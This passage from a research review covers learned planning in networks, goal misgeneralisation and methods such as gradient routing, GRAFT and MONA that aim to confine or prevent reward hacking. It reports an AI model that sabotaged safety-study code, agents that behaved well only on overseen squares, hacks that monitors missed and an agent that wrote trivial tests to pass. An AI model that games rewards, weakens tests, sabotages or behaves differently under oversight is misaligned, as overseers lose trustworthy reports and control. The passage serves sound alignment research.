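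The study tested a chess network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to capture it, and White gives checkmate with a rook. The network keeps separate activity for each square of the board. If it looks ahead, its activity on the square where the rook will land should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its activity for one square, at one layer, into a run on the original board. At layer 10, copying the activity for the landing square of the player's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's landing square, copying the most influential of the other squares lowered the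 log odds by only 0.55.

They also found an attention head (a component that moves information between squares) that often carries information from the second move's landing square back to the first's. Setting one of its roughly 4,000 attention weights to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the second move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

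This head is only part of the mechanism. Of the network's 360 heads, 78 follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the square where the second move lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. As in Sokoban, a boundary between layers would probably cut through the mechanism.

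Search requires comparing options as well as looking ahead, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares lines of play. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good lines. Disturbing the activity for a later move in one line often made the first move of the other more likely, which suggests that the network weighs the lines against each other. Cruz also found weak traces of look-ahead as far as the player's fourth move. He could not determine whether the look-ahead was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and neither study identified an objective that scores the lines.

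### A winning move that the last layers discard

The network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Using similar selection rules, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

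The look-ahead still worked in the puzzles the network got wrong. The same squares and the same attention head influenced the result, and probes could still predict the later moves. But the late layers shifted towards safe play, and 87.3 per cent of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers changed the activity at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made the network solve 519 it had previously failed, but also fail 129 it had previously solved.

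The training target wasn't responsible for these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues gave the same puzzles to the tree search that produces Leela's training data, and on average 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. They suggest that the network learned to prefer safe moves, which serves it well in ordinary games, and carried that preference over to unusual positions.

Someone who had found the look-ahead and read off the move it favoured would have wrongly predicted the network's choice in these puzzles. A boundary around the look-ahead wouldn't have contained the fault either. In 63.4 per cent of the cases, the correct move still ranked first until the last processing step, which suggests that most of the overriding happened there. Even if training in parts isolated a search, developers would still have to check how the rest of the network used the search's results.

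### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

The third line of evidence concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer can often learn a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues propose that it does this by running its own gradient descent in the forward pass.

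Suppose a prompt contains pairs of numbers, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a new x for which the model must supply y. One method is to fit the rule y = wx, starting from w = 0. With a learning rate of η, one step of gradient descent on half the summed squared error gives

$$w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \quad \text{and so the prediction} \quad w\,x_{\text{new}} = \sum_i \eta\, y_i\,(x_i\, x_{\text{new}})$$

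The simplest kind of attention layer can compute exactly this sum. It multiplies the new item by each earlier one and uses the results to weight what the earlier items contribute. A stack of layers can therefore carry out several steps, one per layer. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new x is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the prediction is 3 after one step, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three, approaching the correct answer of 6.

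Von Oswald and colleagues report that training does produce this algorithm in small transformers built only from such layers. They expected it to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in general. In a sequel, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), they hypothesise more broadly that training a transformer to predict the next item in a sequence produces an optimiser of this kind inside it.

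The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the evidence for learned optimisers as overwhelming in simple supervised tasks, but reports very little research on more complex ones. It also calls for better ways to distinguish learned optimisation from other forms of in-context learning. Some of the evidence consists of proofs about what transformers can compute. For example, Bai and colleagues proved that a transformer with 2L layers can simulate L steps of gradient descent on a small network. Such a proof doesn't show that training a language model on text produces that algorithm.

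This optimiser adjusts a rule for making predictions and doesn't choose among actions, so Taufeeque and colleagues say that it doesn't amount to agentic behaviour. Its objective is to reduce the error on the examples in the prompt, although the network can follow the gradient of that error without calculating the error. This objective fits the training signal, which also rewards accurate predictions. The work therefore supports the first claim only in a broad sense and doesn't support the third.

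If each layer carries out one step, the optimisation is spread across the network's layers. In the number example, removing the last two of the three layers would leave a network that still optimises but does it less well, predicting 3 instead of 5.25.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Evidence that agents learn wrong goals comes mostly from different systems. The classic case is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often missed it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

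This is the red-door problem in a real experiment, and more varied training data reduced it. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often if it was in a random place in some of their training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that quite a small variation could be enough. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to collect them throughout the level.

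*CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, which its developers call ACE. Their agent first trained on levels where the coin was always at the right, then continued learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin was elsewhere. It learned to go for the coin. This is the developers' own result, and their agent had the advantage of practising on levels where going right and getting the coin were different goals.

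A CoinRun agent could run to the end out of habit, like the agent that walks to the green arrow, so the experiment supports the third claim only as a description of behaviour. The remedies that worked all gave the agent more varied experience, which splitting a network into parts doesn't do by itself.

### Reward hacking that spread

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, is an important experiment on language models. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to hack rewards and then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic uses, according to their summary, which the newsletter thezvi quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked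 to help with code for the safety study itself, it tried to sabotage the work, as The Decoder reports in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage*.

The hacks themselves earned a high reward, so only part of this behaviour departed from the training signal. The sabotage is better evidence that the model learned a wrong tendency, because it went beyond the coding tasks.

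The researchers then applied standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat tests but was still misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions to complete a job. The model may have had different tendencies in different contexts, and training may have changed only some of those tendencies. Or it may have had one objective and learned to conceal it in chats. The first explanation assumes less, but the results fit both, so they don't show that the model had a stable objective.

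Three measures worked against the wider misbehaviour: preventing the reward hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts present reward hacking as acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack but did not misbehave more widely. Similar rewards for similar behaviour therefore led to different tendencies, depending on how the prompt described the task. This fits Turner's point that a reward doesn't by itself determine what a model learns to pursue. Other researchers have tried to remove reward hacking by routing it into one part of a model.

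A model could also learn to pursue the reward process itself, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking on its alignment blog. OpenAI defines a reward-seeker as a model that represents whatever is grading it and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification.

Reward hacking alone doesn't meet the definition, because a model can repeat a trick that worked without representing the grader. Even if a model does represent the grader, its objective may be hard to identify. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which is explicitly speculative, distinguishes between a model that aims for high reward over the whole episode, one that aims to have each action reinforced, and one that aims to be deployed. All three could behave identically for much of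 training.

### Which system supports which claim

| System | The model searches | It has a stable objective | The objective differs from the training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Well supported | Partly supported, but nobody has found a score for whole plans | Slightly, in how it comes to prefer short routes |
| Leela's chess network | Look-ahead well supported, with some evidence of comparing lines | Not identified | Some outputs depart from the training target, but late layers cause this, not the look-ahead |
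| Small transformers learning from examples | Supported on simple tasks, for prediction rules and not actions | Reducing error on the examples in the prompt | No evidence |
| CoinRun agents | Not shown | Consistent behaviour, with no internal objective identified | Supported as a description of behaviour |
| Language model trained on hackable coding tasks | Not shown | Unclear, because behaviour varied with context | Wider misconduct went beyond the rewarded hacks |

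The Sokoban network comes closest to satisfying all three claims, but it differs from the training signal in a harmless way. The clearest wrong goals appear in systems where an internal search wasn't established. A dangerous mesa-optimiser could plausibly combine the planner from one study with the wrong goal from another, but none was observed in these studies. A more direct test would train a Sokoban agent on levels where the targets always had some misleading feature, such as a colour, and then move that feature elsewhere. If the agent began pushing boxes to the wrong squares, researchers could check whether that feature started the backward paths in its planner.

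The evidence on location is more consistent. In Sokoban and chess networks, the relevant computation passes through many layers, and gradient descent in context can use one layer per step. Dividing a network into early and late layers is therefore a poor way to isolate a search. A region with some units from every layer would suit these mechanisms better, and gradient routing lets developers choose one before training. In the Sokoban planner, related computations gathered in a limited set of channels without anyone directing them there. Developers would need to make a particular unwanted tendency gather in the chosen region and prevent a second copy from forming elsewhere.

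## Can gradient masking confine a capability or tendency to one part?

Between 2024 and October 2026, researchers tested whether gradient routing can confine story topics, a language, scientific subjects and reward hacking to a part of a network that they can then delete. Reward hacking is the most relevant case because it is a tendency rather than knowledge, so it is closer to a wrong mesa-objective.

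### How the masks work

Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 as a change to the chain rule. Each value in a network feeds into later values and finally into the loss. Ordinary training works out how a value v affects the loss by adding up its effects through every later value u that it feeds directly. Gradient routing multiplies each of these effects by a weight α, which developers can set separately for each training example z:

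$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z)}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\ \frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z)}{\tilde{\partial} u}\ \frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

The tildes mark derivatives that already include the weights. If every α is 1, the formula gives ordinary training. If an α is 0, no learning signal from that example passes back along that connection. Suppose v affects the loss at a rate of 2 through one later value and 3 through another, so its ordinary gradient is 5. If developers set the first α to 0 for texts about viruses, the gradient is 3 on those texts and 5 on all others. The line of code shown earlier for a masked layer is enough to implement this.

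To remove a capability from a language model, Cloud and colleagues follow three steps, which they call expand, route, ablate:

1. They add new neurons to some of the network's layers.
2. They train the whole network from scratch. On labelled examples of the unwanted capability, they mask gradients so that the original neurons in those layers learn little or nothing, and the new neurons learn normally.
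3. They delete the new neurons, then train briefly on ordinary data to repair the damage.

### Digits, viruses and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues achieved a clean separation in a network that compresses each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, with a penalty that discouraged large values. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but its output for 0 to 4 was almost constant. This separation is difficult to achieve because a network trained on only one set of digits normally encodes the other set well too.

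The results were messier in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they trained the model for 32 steps on general web text to repair it. They then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by retraining it on two examples.

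| Text | Rise in loss right after deletion | Rise in loss after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology, leaving out the 20 routed words | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

The deletion at first hurt general text more than virology. The damage became selective only after the repair, when the rise in loss was almost six times as large on virology as on general text. The effect extended well beyond the 20 routed words, so the model had lost more than the ability to produce them. But two examples are a weak attack, and most of the increase in virology loss had disappeared by the end.

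Cloud and colleagues also tried to separate two aims. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond it should reach and a ghost it should avoid. The reward system distinguishes the two only on squares under oversight. The agent's input shows which squares are under oversight, so it can learn to behave well only there. No reward function based on the available information can rule this out.

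The agent's network has two experts and a gate that mixes their outputs. When the agent reached a diamond under oversight, the episode trained only the diamond expert and the gate, which learned to favour that expert. Episodes that ended at a ghost under oversight trained the ghost expert in the same way. All other episodes trained the whole network. After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert.

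With 1 per cent of squares under oversight, the diamond expert did clearly better than the alternatives. At 5 per cent, it did about as well as they did with six times as much oversight. One alternative agent received a penalty for reaching a ghost under oversight and a reward for reaching any other square. It learned to avoid those ghosts and seek out nearby ghosts without oversight. Another agent, trained only on episodes whose ending was known, failed to learn the task.

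The ghost is a wrong goal in the everyday sense, so this experiment is closer to inner misalignment than the virology experiment. However, each expert received the full state of the grid and could learn to navigate by itself. Deleting the ghost expert therefore doesn't show that developers could remove a goal from a planner while keeping the planner.

### Why missing labels matter

If developers could label every unwanted example, they could leave those examples out of the training data, so routing is more useful when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. Whenever labelling was incomplete, routing removed more of this ability than filtering out the labelled stories did.

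Their explanation is absorption, and a toy calculation shows how the removable part could take up what the network learns from unlabelled stories. Suppose a network needs one feature of strength 1 to predict forest stories. The main part supplies a and the removable part supplies b, so the error is 1 − a − b. Training increases the contribution of each part that is allowed to learn, at a rate proportional to the error, until the error is gone or the researchers switch to other data.

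| Training | Strength in the main part, a | Strength in the removable part, b |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled stories only, with both parts active | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Labelled and unlabelled stories in turn | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Labelled stories until b is 0.8, then unlabelled ones | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The same, with the removable part switched off for unlabelled stories | 1 | 0.8 |

Deleting the removable part leaves only a. In the third case, the labelled stories have already produced most of the feature, so the unlabelled ones leave little error for the main part to learn from. In the last case, the main part has to learn the whole feature itself, so the deletion doesn't remove any of it.

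DEMix, an older language model design, resembles the last case. It gives each kind of data its own expert and activates only that expert in the forward pass. In the forest experiment, the forest expert was active only on labelled forest stories. Unlabelled forest stories went through the other expert, which learned about forests from them and had far more training data overall. Unless every forest story was labelled, the model predicted forest stories better without the forest expert than with it. Keeping the parts further apart during training therefore made the capability harder to remove.

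### Measuring what leaks

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a network's main part learns from unlabelled examples, and also changes the masking. The original version blocks gradients flowing back through certain activations, which disturbs learning in earlier layers and still lets some weights in the main part change. The new version computes every gradient as usual, then sets those of the main part to zero. On clearly harmless data, it switches off the removable part in the forward pass so that the main part learns to work without it. It trains the whole network on uncertain data.

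The researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is that number divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens, which here is 0.7 per cent. Filtering has a leakage of 100 per cent by definition, because an ordinary model learns normally from every example the filter misses.

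Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text had no label. It fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These figures are encouraging, but the case was easy because Spanish and English share few words and the researchers removed labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss one kind of example consistently.

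Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by comparing how strongly different texts update each part when no masks apply. Spanish text updated the removable part much more strongly than English text did, and more strongly than it updated the main part, as expected if absorption occurs. But the main part received updates of similar size from both languages, which doesn't explain why it learned so little Spanish. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates also matters.

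### One training run in place of several

A developer may want to give virologists a model that knows virology and everyone else a model that doesn't. The most reliable way is to train a separate model for each group on filtered data, but this is very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that uses gradient routing to approximate several such models in one training run.

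GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject next to a large core that is always active. A text on virology passes through the core and the virology module. It always trains the module, but it trains the core only with a probability the developers set. General text trains the core, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the core adapts to its presence. For unlabelled text, GRAM switches on and trains every module so that absorption can occur. After training, developers delete whichever modules a given user shouldn't have.

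Roland and colleagues score models with a compute ratio, because the same drop in loss takes more training at some points than at others. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss on each subject at every step. For a model M and a subject D, the ratio is

$$\text{CR}(M, D) = \frac{\text{step at which the ordinary model first matched } M\text{'s loss on } D}{\text{step at which the ordinary model reached its own final loss on } D}$$

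The researchers read both steps off a smooth curve fitted to the record. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and matched M's virology loss by step 6,000, M's virology ratio is 0.6. Developers want a ratio near 1 on the subjects they keep and the lowest possible ratio on those they remove.

The first test used a model with 26 million parameters and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The last column of the table gives the ratio after someone tries to restore the removed topics with a little further training. MaxEnt is meant to make an ordinary model forget a subject after training.

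| Method | General stories | Topics to keep | Topics to remove | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate models on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A ratio of 0.77 on a removed topic suggests that the removal worked, because models that never trained on the topic scored 0.78. A model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens from stories about other things. DEMix also scored low on removed topics, but that doesn't show successful removal, because it did badly on everything. Its experts share no large core, so each had to learn basic language from its own data, and some had very little data.

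In a more realistic test, a model with 800 million parameters learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in separate modules. GRAM again came close to filtering, but so did a simpler method that trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small adapter (a set of extra weights) for each subject. With complete labels, routing therefore had no clear advantage in removing a subject. When the researchers took away half the labels, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters.

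Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind the ordinary model's, although they point out in a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog that larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because the researchers trained only one model of each size with each method. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored oddly high on the subject it was meant to keep, which they attribute to its settings.

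Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models, according to the same summary. It is unknown how well the separation holds up when developers later train a model to follow instructions. This matters for inner alignment because the reward hacking described in the previous section arose during reinforcement learning, after pretraining.

### What the separation costs

Critics of training in parts expect undivided systems to outcompete divided ones, so it matters how much performance a model loses by being divided. Shilov and colleagues measured this loss by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared routing with two data filters, one that dropped biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A penalty of 38 per cent means that an ordinary model could have reached the same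 score with 38 per cent less compute.

| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for biology | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Stricter filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient routing | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters improve general knowledge because they free up training time for other articles. Routing has a small penalty on general knowledge, which the paper gives as 5 per cent in one place and 6 per cent in another. The larger penalty is on neighbouring subjects, which overlap with biology.

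The removal held up well against retraining. The routed model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model, as many as the strictly filtered model. A model made to forget biology after training, using a standard unlearning method, needed only 13 million.

These penalties depend heavily on the details of the masking. On the same task, the original version of gradient routing finished training at about the level the biology filter had reached a fifth of the way through its own training. Even the improved version has a drawback for developers who want to keep the specialised part for some users. Before the deletion, the routed model had learned biology with a compute penalty of 85 per cent, because only a small part of each layer could learn from biology articles. Looser masks reduced this penalty and still allowed strong removal afterwards.

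With GRAM, performance on general stories fell by the equivalent of 6 per cent of the ordinary model's training, 2 percentage points more than with filtering. This loss rose to about 12 per cent in a separate set of tests with 4 to 20 topics. At 800 million parameters, the general score stayed close to the ordinary model's, and the modules added at most 10 per cent to the active weights in the layers they extend. Performance losses and added weights of this size would not by themselves rule out training a model in parts. But the parts in these experiments were small and specialised, and none of the experiments separated a skill that the rest of the model needs all the time, such as planning.

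### Two adapters for reward hacking

The latest work applies routing to a tendency, reward hacking. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to stop it with a monitor that recognises only some hacks. Penalising the hacks it flags could push the model towards those it misses. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), therefore leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which parts of the model to update.

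GRAFT starts from a pretrained model, freezes its weights and adds two adapters of equal size to every layer. The retain adapter is meant to learn the task, and the forget adapter is meant to learn the hacking. During training, three rules apply:

| Situation | Active adapters | Update to the retain adapter | Update to the forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags the answer | Both | None | Doubled |
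| The monitor doesn't flag the answer | Both | Normal | Normal |
| Anchor task | Retain only | Normal | None |

After training, developers delete the forget adapter and release the model with only the retain adapter. The anchor tasks are the only part of training that directly scores the model in this form. Ideally, an anchor task is similar to the main task but can't be hacked.

The doubling keeps the monitor from in effect penalising flagged answers. Blocking one of two equal adapters roughly halves how strongly training reinforces a flagged answer. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, and training would again favour the hacks that the monitor misses.

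A further adjustment concerns the average with which each reward is compared. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question, strengthens those that score above the group's average and weakens those below it. Suppose a group contains two flagged hacks and one honest solution, each with a reward of 1, and one failure with a reward of 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest solution scores +0.25 and the failure −0.75. The retain adapter learns only from these two, so on balance it would learn mostly what to avoid. GRAFT leaves flagged answers out of the average, which becomes 0.5, and the two scores become +0.5 and −0.5. (The algorithm also divides by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't affect the point.)

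### The test with 8 billion parameters

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both its solution and the code that checked it, so it could earn the reward by tampering with that code. The monitor always caught one crude form of tampering but never the subtler forms. Before reinforcement learning, the model had been trained on examples that left it hacking at a modest rate, which made hacks easier to find during reinforcement learning.

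| Model | Share of answers that hack |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Trained with a penalty for flagged answers | About 26% |
| Trained with two adapters but no routing, one adapter then deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT before deletion | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the crude hack, but the model learned a subtle one. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Developers who relied on the monitor could have concluded that this model never hacked. The version without routing shows that the extra adapter and the anchor tasks do not by themselves explain GRAFT's result.

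GRAFT's model also learned the task. On puzzles where tampering was impossible, its solve rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's, similar to the best alternatives. GRAFT's advantage was smaller under other conditions. When only half the puzzles allowed hacking, inoculation prompting matched it on both measures.

The result is weaker evidence of absorption than the figures might suggest. The complete model learned the crude hack, which earned full reward, and the subtle hacks never became common, so the retain adapter had few unflagged hacks to learn from. The outcome is still useful, since the penalty produced the opposite, but it depends on the monitor catching a hack that the model finds easily.

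The forget adapter had learned somewhat more than the original trick. On a different set of programming problems, the complete model hacked 39.6 per cent of the time, mostly in a way that the puzzles hadn't allowed. The starting model hacked 11.5 per cent of the time, and deleting the forget adapter lowered the complete model's rate to 9.9 per cent. In four of five further variations with prompts less like those in training, the complete model hacked about as often as the starting model, and deleting the adapter lowered performance on the task by 3 to 7 points. The adapter seems to have held a fairly broad hacking habit that was still tied to a familiar format, along with some useful skills.

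### Smaller and larger models

Ward and colleagues also tested GRAFT in six toy tasks with a model of 135 million parameters. In one, the model answers simple questions and gets a small extra reward for adding certain filler words, one of which the monitor misses. Penalising flagged answers taught the model to use that word consistently. Under GRAFT, the complete model didn't learn to favour hacks that the monitor missed, and deleting the forget adapter reduced both detected and undetected hacks. These results are weaker evidence about the effect of routing alone, because the anchor steps used the same tasks with a penalty for flagged answers. Without any anchor steps, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six tasks and below the starting model's in another.

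The largest test trained Qwen3-32B to imitate a fixed set of recordings of other AI systems doing programming tasks, so the model received no reward. Half the recordings contained reward hacking, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those, so about 44 per cent of the unlabelled recordings still contained hacks.

They then tested the trained models on 99 new tasks, with a prompt that explicitly asked for a hack. The GRAFT model never hacked. A model trained on perfectly filtered recordings hacked on roughly 30 per cent of the tasks, as did the original model without extra training. A model with two adapters but no routing hacked on about 80 per cent. GRAFT also matched perfect filtering in the share of tasks solved correctly.

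GRAFT beat perfect filtering, which keeps new hacks out of the training data but leaves the original model's existing tendency to hack. GRAFT's retain adapter was trained alongside an adapter that favoured hacking, so honest recordings may have taught it to counteract that adapter. This effect would remain after the hacking adapter was deleted. If this is right, part of the result is an overcorrection rather than a clean removal. Ward and colleagues note that a model that won't hack when told to is disobeying its user, which isn't always desirable.

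The finding also comes from a single training run for each method. Even ignoring differences between runs, no hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Without the prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than 5 per cent of tasks. These included the version without routing, which solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did.

### How GRAFT might work, and how it fails

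Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for why the retain adapter learns so little from hacks that the monitor doesn't flag. One is that the complete model may already be earning its reward from flagged hacks, and so rarely try others. This fits the 8-billion-parameter test. It doesn't fit the test on recordings, where the examples were fixed, or some of the toy tasks, where unflagged hacks kept appearing.

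Another explanation is that the forget adapter already makes unflagged hacks likely, so they produce only small updates. In the forest calculation, this effect accounts for the whole benefit, because both parts learn equally fast from the remaining error. Ward's group calls this effect "inoculation" and uses "absorption" only for the case where the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update. Cloud's original account of absorption covers both effects.

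The evidence for a larger share is weak. In exploratory toy experiments, the sizes of the updates didn't separate by adapter as clearly as Shilov and colleagues reported for Spanish and English. The test on recordings provides a little indirect evidence. The researchers trained a forget adapter on labelled hacks first, froze it, and then trained the retain adapter. GRAFT, which trains both together, did better. A frozen adapter can make updates smaller but can't take up any learning, so something beyond inoculation may be involved, though a comparison of single runs can't settle this.

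GRAFT fails if what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks doesn't carry over to unflagged ones. It also failed in one version of a toy sorting task, where the complete model came to hack on every prompt and so produced no honest answers for training to strengthen. A penalty did slightly better there because it changed what the model tried. Useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did.

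The tests favoured GRAFT in some respects. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties were known to lead to undetected hacking, but didn't measure how often that happens in practice. Their monitors for reinforcement learning were simple rules whose blind spots were also simple, whereas developers would probably use another language model. In the test on recordings, they picked the labelled hacks at random. A suitable anchor task may also be hard to find, since developers would have to know that it can't be hacked.

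### A tendency that nobody flags

These experiments show that developers can often move a capability or tendency into a removable part if they can recognise some examples of it. A wrong mesa-objective may produce no recognisable examples during training. If every training door is red, for example, a monitor has nothing to flag and both adapters learn the same behaviour. GRAFT is then the same as the version without routing, which still hacked on about 22 per cent of puzzles in one test and 80 per cent of prompted tasks in the other.

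Developers could produce examples by adding a few mazes with blue doors and red boxes. But they could also train on those mazes directly, and the CoinRun experiments suggest that a little variety can be enough. Routing would be more useful if direct training taught the agent to hide its objective, or if the objective affected its behaviour in too many ways for training examples to cover. A deceptively aligned model could defeat both methods.

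It is also unclear whether routing could separate an objective from the search that pursues it. These studies measured losses and behaviour, and didn't establish that any of the networks contained a search. The Sokoban network would be a good test, because researchers already know roughly how it plans. They could train it on levels where the targets usually share a colour, and route updates from the few flagged episodes in which it pushes a box to the wrong coloured square into one chosen part. After deleting that part, they could check whether the planner still builds paths and whether those paths now start from the real targets.

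## Does giving each part its own objective keep the learned goal in line?

With gradient routing, developers choose which parameters each example updates. They can also choose which reward is used to train each action or output. Developers who separate objectives hope to keep success on one from reinforcing bad behaviour on another.

### Approval in place of later rewards

MONA is a version of process supervision in which the reward for each step doesn't depend on what actually happens afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through an unwanted strategy that only works over several steps. For example, an agent might weaken a test and then pass it. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because the reward for passing also reinforces weakening the test.

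The two methods differ in the return, the number that training uses to decide how strongly to reinforce the action at step i:

$$G_i^{\text{ordinary}} = \sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j, \qquad\qquad G_i^{\text{MONA}} = r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

The ordinary return adds up the reward r at each step until the last step, T, using a discount γ between 0 and 1 to give later rewards less weight. MONA's return is just the immediate reward plus approval, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if their steps make sense to the overseer.

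Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B at the first of two steps. A leads to a reward of 10 at the second step, but the overseer sees no point in it and gives it an approval of 0. B leads to a reward of 6 at the second step, and the overseer gives it an approval of 1. There is no other reward at the first step, and the discount factor γ is 1.

| First action | Approval | Later reward | Ordinary return | MONA return |
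|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours A, even though the return it maximises here includes the approval. MONA favours B however large A's later reward is. Heavy discounting in ordinary training is less dependable because the discount factor γ needed depends on the size of that reward. Ordinary training would favour B if γ were below 0.25, but if A led to a reward of 100, γ would have to be below about 0.01.

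MONA still trains the second step on its own reward, so an agent that happens to take A can learn to collect the 10, but the choice of A gets no credit for it. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that, under MONA's objective, an agent gains nothing from influencing any state or reward after the current step. It can still gain by influencing the approval, for instance by making a bad action look good.

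### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards at each step. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score, so the later reward dominated, as in the example with A and B.

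After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

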